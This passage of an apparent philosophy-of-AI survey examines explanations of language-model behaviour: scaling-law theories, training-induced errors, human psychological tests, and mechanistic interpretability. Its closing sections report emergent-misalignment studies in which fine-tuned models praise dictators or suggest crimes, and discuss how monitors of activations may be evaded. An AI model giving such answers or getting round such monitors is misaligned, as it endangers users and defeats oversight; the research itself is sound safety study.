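An early attempt to answer those questions came from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They proposed that what a network knows comes in separate chunks, or "quanta", which it learns in order of how often it needs them. Suppose, for instance, that the *k*th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*². A network that has learned the first *n* skills still does badly whenever it needs one of the others, and their combined frequency is proportional to

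$$\sum_{k>n}\frac{1}{k^2}\approx\frac{1}{n}$$

If a network twice the size can hold twice as many skills, its excess loss halves. Training for longer helps less, because skill number 2*n* comes up only a quarter as often as skill number *n*, so the network needs about four times as much training to learn it. More generally, if the frequencies fall as 1/*k*ᵃ, with *a* greater than 1, excess loss falls as a power of size with exponent *a* − 1, and as a power of training with exponent (*a* − 1)/*a*.

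Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the observed scaling exponent. But according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), their scaling model usually underestimates the exponent for training. That model also predicts that making a network bigger doesn't help if *a* is 1, which is clearly wrong.

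Even so, the model has the right form for an explanation. It is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, since it explains the capacity to predict text in terms of many simpler capacities, or skills. It doesn't depend on how a network realises each skill, so it could cover networks that work differently inside. But it lacks good evidence that real networks have separate skills of this kind.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. It can do this only if the directions for different features overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. In a space with *m* dimensions, the squared components of a vector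 of length 1 add up to 1, so each is 1/*m* on average, and so is the squared overlap between two randomly chosen directions. Doubling a network's width therefore roughly halves the interference.

Liu and colleagues tested whether this produces a scaling law by training small networks to compress data with many features into far fewer dimensions and then recover it. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting called weight decay, which normally shrinks a network's weights. With little superposition, the networks ignored the rarer features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With a lot of superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for several quite different frequency distributions, but not when a few features were much more common than the rest.

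Liu and colleagues looked at four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the directions for different tokens shrank roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This is encouraging but not decisive, because wider language models are usually deeper too. To attribute the exponent to width, they have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls in a similar way.

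If superposition causes the scaling law, the law no longer looks like a brute fact. In the small networks, changing the amount of superposition changed the law, which is what we would expect if superposition were a cause. The explanation also holds under multiple realisation. Two networks trained from different seeds may represent the same feature along different directions, but only the typical size of the overlaps between directions matters for the loss. The explanation resembles Putnam's account of why a square peg doesn't fit a round hole, which mentions the shapes and leaves out the atoms.

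### Where the exponent comes from

Theories published in 2026 disagree about whether the exponent depends on the training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that it does, and calculate it as follows:

1. Words that are further apart tell us less about each other. The correlation between tokens *n* places apart falls roughly as *n*^−*β*.
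2. In a sample of *P* tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√*P*.
3. The longest distance over which a network can learn to use correlations therefore grows as *P*^(1/2*β*).
4. A longer usable context makes the next token less uncertain. The remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as *n*^−*γ*.
5. Putting the distance from step 3 into step 4 gives

$$L - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

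In TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, *γ* is about 0.325 and *β* about 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on both collections, and the measured exponents were consistent with the predictions over most of the range they examined.

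This is much harder to dismiss as a redescription, since nobody adjusted the theory to fit the loss curves it predicts. However, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated *γ* from trained language models, because there are too many possible contexts to measure it by counting. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that *γ* is a property of the text itself. The experiments also tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models can use over 100,000.

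Liu and Gore defend the opposite view, that the exponents are the same for a wide range of texts. Their formula for the excess loss is

$$L - L_\infty = u\,\tau^{-1/3} + v\,m^{-1} + w\,\ell^{-1}$$

where *τ* is training time (adjusted for the size of the training steps), *m* is width and *ℓ* is the number of layers. They attribute the 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the network's predictions become more confident, softmax makes the training signal weaker, and learning slows down in a predictable way. The width term comes from superposition, and the depth term from layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. The text affects only the coefficients *u*, *v* and *w*. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37. They admit that the Pythia evidence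 for the other two terms is weaker.

| Theory | Where the power law comes from | If the statistics of the text change |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Some skills are much rarer than others | The exponent changes |
| Liu and colleagues | Features overlap in a limited space | The exponent for width usually stays near 1 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | More data makes longer contexts usable | The exponent for data changes |
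| Liu and Gore | Softmax, superposition and averaging across layers | Only the coefficients change |

Both sides may be right about different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early on, while the network's predictions are still vague, and settle near 1/3 later. Other results are mixed. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), transformers that learned to predict random walks on graphs followed scaling laws even when the data had no power-law structure, so scaling laws don't require it. But Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) derives a scaling law for width from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare, and its curves closely match experiments on real text.

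A smooth curve is weak evidence for any of these theories, because several mechanisms can produce one. Researchers can learn more by looking for the proposed mechanism inside the network, as *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) does. Its results only partly fit the softmax theory. In some attention heads, the scores grew during training with an exponent close to 1/3, but the scores for the next token did not. Retraining networks on texts with different statistics would also be a good test, since the theories imply different results.

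### Errors explained by the training task

The second group of regularities concerns which questions a model gets wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain many errors by the model's training task, a strategy they borrow from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on buried food. We can explain this difference by what the birds need to do, without examining their brains.

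McCoy and colleagues inferred that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the task, the correct answer or the input is common in such text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. Here are some of GPT-4's accuracies:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (the answer is a likely sentence) | 53% (the answer is an unlikely one) |
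| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (the usual rules) | 23% (unusual rules) |
| Writing a message in a simple cipher | 21% (the message is a likely sentence) | 11% (the message is an unlikely one) |

The gaps described earlier for decoding ciphers and counting letters come from the same experiments. To decode one common cipher, you move each letter back 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 could do this for the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12 places, which is far rarer online but no harder, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is wrong, but it is the sort of sentence we would expect a text predictor to produce.

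Developers now train many models to reason as well as predict text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that generates a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

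At first, o1-preview seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks. This could have been because the tests were too easy, so the team made some of them harder. When asked to sort words that all began with *i*, for example, the model did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens for rare versions of some tasks, even when its accuracy hardly changed. It scored 100% on forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on forming them from the second letters, but used many more tokens for the second task. The number of reasoning tokens is thus a rough substitute for the reaction times that psychologists use to study people.

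OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and much stronger models have followed, so these effects may be smaller now. The explanation has also become more flexible. In 2023, it led to fairly definite predictions based on models' training in next-word prediction. For o1-preview, McCoy and colleagues attributed the improvement to training in reasoning and the remaining errors to next-word prediction. This is plausible, but they could have explained a larger or smaller improvement equally well. To make a definite prediction, they would need to know how strongly each kind of training affects the result.

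### Giving a model a human test

Psychologists study mentalization, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, partly by having people play games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 251 people and 2,099 "agents" (separate runs of language models from four families) on two such games.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. Some of the models played twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to predict the employer's choice first. Their average points per round were:

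| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

Only GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as the human players. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents at three levels of sophistication and outperformed the human players.

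Sohail and colleagues conclude that the models show clear signs of mentalizing, and that the prompt helps by improving their reasoning about the opponent. The last column of the table casts doubt on the second claim for Gemini and DeepSeek. Their predictions of the employer's choices were no better than a coin toss, yet both scored much higher with the new prompt. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more. Perhaps some of the improvement came from becoming harder to exploit, which doesn't require insight into the opponent.

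Besides using scores, Sohail and colleagues fitted several models of the player's reasoning to the sequence of choices, including one that only learns which choices are rewarded and one that also accounts for how its own behaviour influences the opponent. The second of these fitted the human data best. This is better evidence than a score, but it still infers the reasoning from the choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) discusses a similar inference, from a language model's success in predicting people's choices to an explanation of those choices. A preference for safe bets, for example, might come from a dislike of losses, where people direct their attention, or a rule of thumb. A good fit supports the claim that we can predict the choices, but we need further evidence to say what produced them.

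### Why the test may measure something else

A psychological test is useful because people who do well on it also tend to do well at other things, which psychologists learn by studying people. A language model that gets the same score is like nephrite in Kim's example, when every sample so far has been jadeite. The model may have the other abilities too, but we have little reason to expect this from the human data.

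A model can pass a test without having the ability being tested because the test, or something like it, was in its training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders often can't check. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give an old riddle as an example in *Deflating Deflationism*. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash.

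A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few chunks of text rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception. They also point out that people make predictable mistakes without lacking the relevant ability. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know it was Noah.

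Tests designed for people may also miss a model's most important weaknesses. No one writing such a test would check whether someone can count to 30 but not to 29. McCoy and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend choosing tests by considering how the model came to be the way it is.

The number of participants can be misleading too. When 67 people play the inspection game, psychologists observe 67 different brains, whereas about 50 runs of GPT-4.1 show how one set of weights behaves, with some variation from random sampling. More runs would give a better estimate for GPT-4.1, but they wouldn't show whether a network trained from a different seed would play the same way.

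### Do they explain or restate?

The case for treating these regularities as explanations is that we can use them to work out what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-4, for example, would probably have succeeded if it had been given a cipher whose answer was an ordinary sentence. The regularities also apply to networks with different mechanisms. All six language models in the 2024 comparison did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones, although no one had shown that they decode ciphers in the same way. Even with a complete description of each model's mechanism, we might still want to know why the same pattern appears in all of them, and their similar training would be a good answer.

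The objection is that many of these explanations only name the pattern. If "sensitive" just means that GPT-4 makes more mistakes when the answer is unlikely, then "GPT-4 got this wrong because it is sensitive to the probability of the answer" is no better than the claim by Molière's doctor that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". "It got this wrong because it learned to predict internet text" is better, because what GPT-4 learned to do was settled before the mistake and could have been different.

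That claim needs its own evidence, though. McCoy and colleagues varied the questions but not the training. They showed that accuracy depends on how common a text is. If the training explanation is right, a model trained on text where 29 is more common than 30 should have the opposite weakness, but nobody in these studies trained such a model. Such tests are possible on a small scale. Zhao and colleagues changed which grammatical rule their networks were likely to learn by changing the training data, and Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of text with different predicted exponents.

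Even a well-supported explanation of this kind leaves out the steps from the question to the answer. An engineer can't use it to work out which part of the network to change, and it can't explain why GPT-4 wrote about the apocalypse when many other sentences were just as fluent.

### Do beliefs and training compete?

In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she'll look in the basket. If a language model says this too, we might explain its answer by saying that it can represent what others believe. A sceptic may reply that developers trained it to predict text, including many stories like this one, so we can explain its answer without mentioning that ability.

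According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the sceptic has to show that the two explanations compete and that the one about training is better. They doubt both. People's actions can be explained by their neurons and also by their beliefs, and most of us don't think the first explanation rules out the second. Learning to predict text could also be how a model acquires the ability. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a network could memorise the sentence or learn to draw the inference. Training it to predict text could lead to either.

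They also object that explaining an output by the model's training is trivial, because that explanation fits any output. The claim that the model understands false beliefs is riskier, since it implies that the model will succeed on other tests of the same ability. Sohail and colleagues report that models have failed simple modifications of such tests, so that claim has sometimes turned out to be wrong.

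The charge of triviality is fair against someone who says only "it's just predicting the next token", but not against McCoy and colleagues, who predicted which questions models would get wrong and were largely right. Their success doesn't help the sceptic much, because their predictions didn't depend on models being unable to reason. Developers trained o1-preview to reason, and it still did better when the correct answer was a likely one. Similarly, the nutcracker's way of life explains why the species has such a good memory, but each bird still finds its seeds by remembering where they are.

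The two kinds of explanation can compete. If a model outputs the statement "I am in pain", its training on many human descriptions of pain would explain the statement whether or not the model feels anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the explanation that the model is conscious. If the sceptic is right, the statement isn't good evidence that the model is in pain, but it isn't evidence that the model feels no pain either.

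Some sceptics go further and claim that a model's training prevents it from having certain mental states. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that the text a language model generates can't be based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write, or because developers later train it to produce answers that people prefer.

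They are more willing to attribute beliefs and desires to language models than to attribute consciousness to them. On one account, which they take from Fodor, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on what the system does. On this account, a belief can explain a network's answer only if the network contains such a state, and neither its test scores nor its training history can establish that on their own.

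## How does explaining a network compare with explaining a mind?

If a belief is an internal state with the right effects, anyone who explains a network's answer by a belief has to find that state inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is meant to do this. Psychologists have mostly had to infer such states from what people say and do, so a single network is probably easier to explain than a single mind. But it is harder to generalise from one network to others than from one person to others.

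### What mechanistic interpretability claims to provide

Many methods for explaining AI systems explain only single outputs. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input to show which features of that input mattered most. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, accept that such methods are useful but argue that no collection of them will explain how a trained network works as a whole.

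One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If you stick a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the image would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relies on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text. Once we know about these neurons, we can understand the mistake and predict others like it.

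Kästner and Crook think researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a capacity down into simpler functions, work out which parts perform them, and intervene on those parts to check. Their main case is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues, who explained how some of its neurons detect curves:

1. They generated an image for each neuron that activated it as strongly as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons in the first five layers into families, such as those for lines or colour contrasts.
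2. They traced the connections back from the curve neurons to the input. Simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which combine into detectors for curves.
3. They tested a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to a few particular curved objects and not to curves in general. Artificial images ruled this out, because the neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled or not.
4. One of them built a curve detector with the same design by setting its weights by hand. It responded to test images much as the original did.

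The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet a few sentences can describe its algorithm. Kästner and Crook consider the last step a severe test, meaning one that a false explanation would probably have failed. On its own, though, a copy that behaves like the original would show only one way a network could detect curves. The second step shows that InceptionV1 uses this design.

### Four conditions on an explanation

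*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the network itself, not the larger system that people use, which may also include search tools, software that picks the tokens, or several networks working together. If the system's behaviour depends on how these parts interact, explaining one network may not be enough, just as studying one bird may not explain how a flock moves.

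An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is not ontic because there is no aether. Similarly, a researcher who uses a feature to explain an output has to believe that the network has that feature.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but doesn't give the steps. An explanation is *falsifiable*, in the usual sense, if some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

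The causal-mechanistic condition excludes explanations by laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of a metal rod that expands when heated. Saying that all metals expand when heated cites a law but no mechanism. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases their average spacing. The condition also excludes correlations and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign these other explanations to a different kind of research without dismissing them as useless. By their standard, a scaling law could be true and valuable without being a mechanistic explanation.

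The rod example also shows how hard it is to explain something "without gaps". If the forces between atoms were perfectly symmetrical, like those of an ideal spring, the atoms could vibrate more without moving apart on average, so increased vibration alone doesn't explain why the rod expands. To close this gap, we need a law of physics that describes how the forces change with distance. Networks are easier to explain in this respect because their parts interact through arithmetic operations that programmers chose.

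Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to match the network's activations at every stage, not only its outputs. They hold that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, for researchers to extract. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of perfect explanations of one XOR network. Williams and colleagues deny that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose and how precise it has to be. Perhaps the two positions are compatible if a network performs only one computation but we can summarise it in several correct ways.

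### Observation, repetition and intervention

Researchers can read every activation in a network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could see every particle and move atoms at will. Kästner and Crook add that we know a network's architecture, training objective and training data, which is far more than anyone knows about a person's upbringing. Developers do know all this, but outsiders often know much less because many companies keep their models' weights and data secret.

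Psychologists share most of their concepts with the people they study, but a network may use concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if humans could never understand it, and they say that interpretability could fail if networks depend heavily on such concepts. They hope that networks don't, but they offer no argument for this conjecture. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because biologists have often needed new concepts for unfamiliar systems and have managed to invent them.

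Being able to repeat a run exactly may be an even greater advantage than access. A person given the same puzzle twice may do better the second time because they remember it. Psychologists therefore often compare two groups, which tells them the average effect of a treatment but not its effect on any one person. A network with fixed weights keeps nothing from an earlier run unless someone puts it in the input. We can run it on the same sentence with and without an attention head, and any difference in its scores (apart from rounding) must come from removing the head.

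Interventions on networks are also more precise. Neuroscientists learn a lot from brain injuries, but an injury seldom removes exactly the part a theory is about. In a network, we can change one activation and leave everything else in that layer alone. Because of self-repair, though, even a precise measurement of an ablation's effect doesn't tell us what the component normally does.

Kästner and Crook also mention the advantage that developers can build networks to be easier to study, for instance by keeping parts of them linear where this doesn't hurt performance much.

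### From one individual to a population

Psychologists can study a few hundred volunteers and expect many of their results to hold for other people, because humans share ancestors, most of their genes and much of their development. Humans also change little over decades. Sternberg's experiment on memory for digits is more than 50 years old, and people's memories presumably still work the same way.

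A researcher who spends a year analysing one language model has a sample of one, and developers may have replaced that model by the time she publishes. It is also unclear which population the model represents. A result might hold for every network that the same training recipe could produce but not for other current models, or for current models but not for future ones.

Researchers can train a small network repeatedly and compare the results, which psychologists cannot do with a child's upbringing. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained 80 transformers on the same data to see how they differed.

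Kästner and Crook give two reasons to expect insights about one network to transfer to others. First, developers increasingly use the same architectures, which limits the structures that training can produce. Second, what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle implies that systems that do complex tasks efficiently should have similar functional organisation. The idea is that there are fewer ways to do a hard task than an easy one. Block similarly argues that engineering constraints limit the ways to build a thinker. The XOR experiments also fit the principle loosely, since the number of explanations fell when networks had to compute more functions.

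However, we can't infer from the principle how detailed the similarity will be. Two networks could follow the same steps but use different attention heads for each step. Large networks may also have enough spare capacity to solve a problem in several ways at once, in which case efficiency limits them less.

There is a better reason to expect shared mechanisms among fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers often fine-tune many models from the same original, and these models have something like a common ancestor because they all started with the same weights.

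### Is one realiser worth studying?

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that even if mechanisms vary a lot, studying one network or one brain may still teach us about a capacity in general. They think philosophers have confused two kinds of independence, or autonomy, that psychology might have.

*Ontological autonomy* means that psychological kinds aren't identical to kinds in a lower-level science. If neurons and silicon can both realise a memory, having that memory isn't the same as being in a certain type of brain state. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible assumptions. *Methodological autonomy* means that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying what realises it. McGrath and Russin deny that multiple realisation supports this at all.

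Chess illustrates the difference. People can play it with carved pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a computer. A piece is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, whatever its physical properties. If you know the rules and want to use your pawns better, you can ignore what they are made of. But if you have to work out the rules by watching a game, it helps to notice that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, since this suggests that they move in the same way. Coconuts might not give you that clue, but it is still useful when you have it. Psychologists are like the person who doesn't know the rules.

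In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best be "mere implementations" of the symbol-processing systems that psychologists already believed in, in which case psychologists could leave them to others. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation is "mere" only if we already have a full description of what it implements, as we do with chess but rarely do in psychology. A language model might use something like the sentence structures that linguists describe, and we might still learn from it that linguists were wrong about how those structures work.

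They find the same mistake on the opposite side of the debate. Bechtel and Mundale reject multiple realisation partly because brain research has helped psychology. But if multiple realisation doesn't make brain research irrelevant, the usefulness of brain research isn't evidence against multiple realisation.

All this seems right, but interpretability researchers need more. Watching one game tells us only which rules *those* players follow. All chess games share the same rules by definition, whereas two language models with the same capacity may follow different ones. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is therefore a hypothesis about other models that researchers have to test. Testing it is still much easier than starting from nothing, because we know what kind of attention head to look for.

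### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment uses both behavioural and mechanistic explanations. Emergent misalignment happens when a language model learns one narrow bad habit and then starts to behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley's group had registered in advance.

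The group also fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. The first model may have taken on the character of someone who would give people unsafe code without telling them. Such a person would probably give bad answers to other questions too. But if our only evidence for the character is the bad answers, the explanation is circular, like that of Molière's doctor, who says opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

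Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned. For example, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

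The effect also appeared when the researchers gave the reasoning model o3-mini no sample answers and only rewarded it for giving wrong answers. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

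### Finding the persona inside the model

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They measured how active each feature was on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and chose 1,000 candidates whose activity had increased.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations, which researchers call steering, and checked whether its answers became misaligned without becoming incoherent.
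3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect, and found that steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned.
4. They read the texts that activated these features most.

The strongest feature responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. It had become more active in every misaligned model they examined, and this increase perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones.

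The behavioural explanation now has independent support. The feature's label comes from texts that have nothing to do with the experiment, so we can tell whether the persona is active without looking at the model's answers. We can also turn the feature up or down and see whether the answers change. The mechanistic work depended on behaviour too, because only the misaligned answers showed which of the 1,000 candidate features mattered. Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which bad behaviour to look for, it was easy to detect, and the fine-tuning had been brief.

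By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, the explanation still has gaps. It doesn't show step by step how insecure code makes the persona feature more active, or how the feature leads to a particular answer.

The toxic persona feature doesn't account for all of the misaligned behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with this feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. Fine-tuning on obviously bad advice activated sarcasm features, and those models gave more absurd answers. Fine-tuning on subtly bad advice activated an understatement feature instead. Calling all these models "misaligned" gives us one behaviour with several mechanisms, but when we describe their behaviour in more detail, it differs along with the mechanisms, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect.

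### What carried over to other models

GPT-4o is one model, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Later studies used models that anyone can download. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), for example, reports misalignment in every model and domain it covers, at rates between 16.67% and 35%. It also compares features before and after fine-tuning. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to misalignment, but the same meaningful categories of features became more active in all the models, including sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. This evidence is weaker than a match between weights would be, because people sorted the features into categories by hand.

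Williams and colleagues distinguish between "feature" meaning something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and "feature" meaning what that direction represents. A direction in GPT-4o has no exact counterpart in a model with a different number of dimensions. Only what the features represent seems to have carried over.

Nadaf found evidence that the persona exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their activations came from the description of the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions out of 5,120. The four sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets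 would.

Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0%. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

But removing the persona also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the 0% may partly be the result of fine-tuning no longer working. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast that Betley's group found. In his fine-tunes on code, the insecure version led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8% of the time. So the role of intent, which made the persona explanation attractive, isn't visible in this model's answers.

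In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components shared by misaligned models. They fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

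They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what those heads produce in the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, though in the medical copy more than half of the misalignment remained without them. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. However, the rates come from only nine questions, and all three copies began with the same weights. It would be surprising if the same heads had the same effect in a model that another company trained from scratch.

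Other findings give reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is one stable phenomenon. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that it varies across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning help to predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow fine-tuning can cause misalignment but calls the effect much more brittle than earlier work implied.

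That criticism is relevant to one of OpenAI's results. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned insecure code and trained it on correct code for just 35 steps, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a similarly fast recovery that depended largely on differences in answer length in the training data. OpenAI's result may have a different cause, but it would be worth checking answer lengths in its training data before concluding that a persona is easy to switch off.

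### Flexible realisation as an objection to relying on mechanisms for safety

Even if a mechanistic explanation identifies the components that produce a dangerous behaviour, removing them may not prevent it and monitoring them may not give warning of it, because the network may be able to produce the same behaviour in another way. Self-repair shows that networks can compensate for missing parts, and larger networks presumably have more alternatives. Experiments have also shown that a model can produce harmful output while monitors of its activations detect nothing unusual.

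Nadaf, for example, removed the persona from the activations during fine-tuning and also tried three ways of editing it out of the weights afterwards. None of these edits worked. In the clearest case, about 97% of the persona signal formed again in the directions he had cleared.

The best reply to the objection starts from that same result. The network could replace the weights that produced the persona, but it still represented the persona in the same directions, so a monitor on those directions should still have detected the signal when it came back. An explanation based on what the network represents may therefore still hold when particular weights or heads change, while an explanation based on those parts is fragile. The multiple realisation debate leads us to expect this, since a function can stay the same when its realisers differ. Researchers have to find out whether a given network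 has such a common representation, and they can't assume that it will still be there if someone trains the network to avoid detection.

The reply can also point out that the alternative, testing a model's behaviour, has limits. Nobody can test a model on every input, and a test can't detect behaviour it doesn't trigger. Wang and colleagues mixed different amounts of bad data into the training set. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on their test for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. So a mechanism researchers only partly understood gave an earlier warning than the model's behaviour did. Kästner and Crook likewise recommend using mechanistic research alongside testing, not instead of it.

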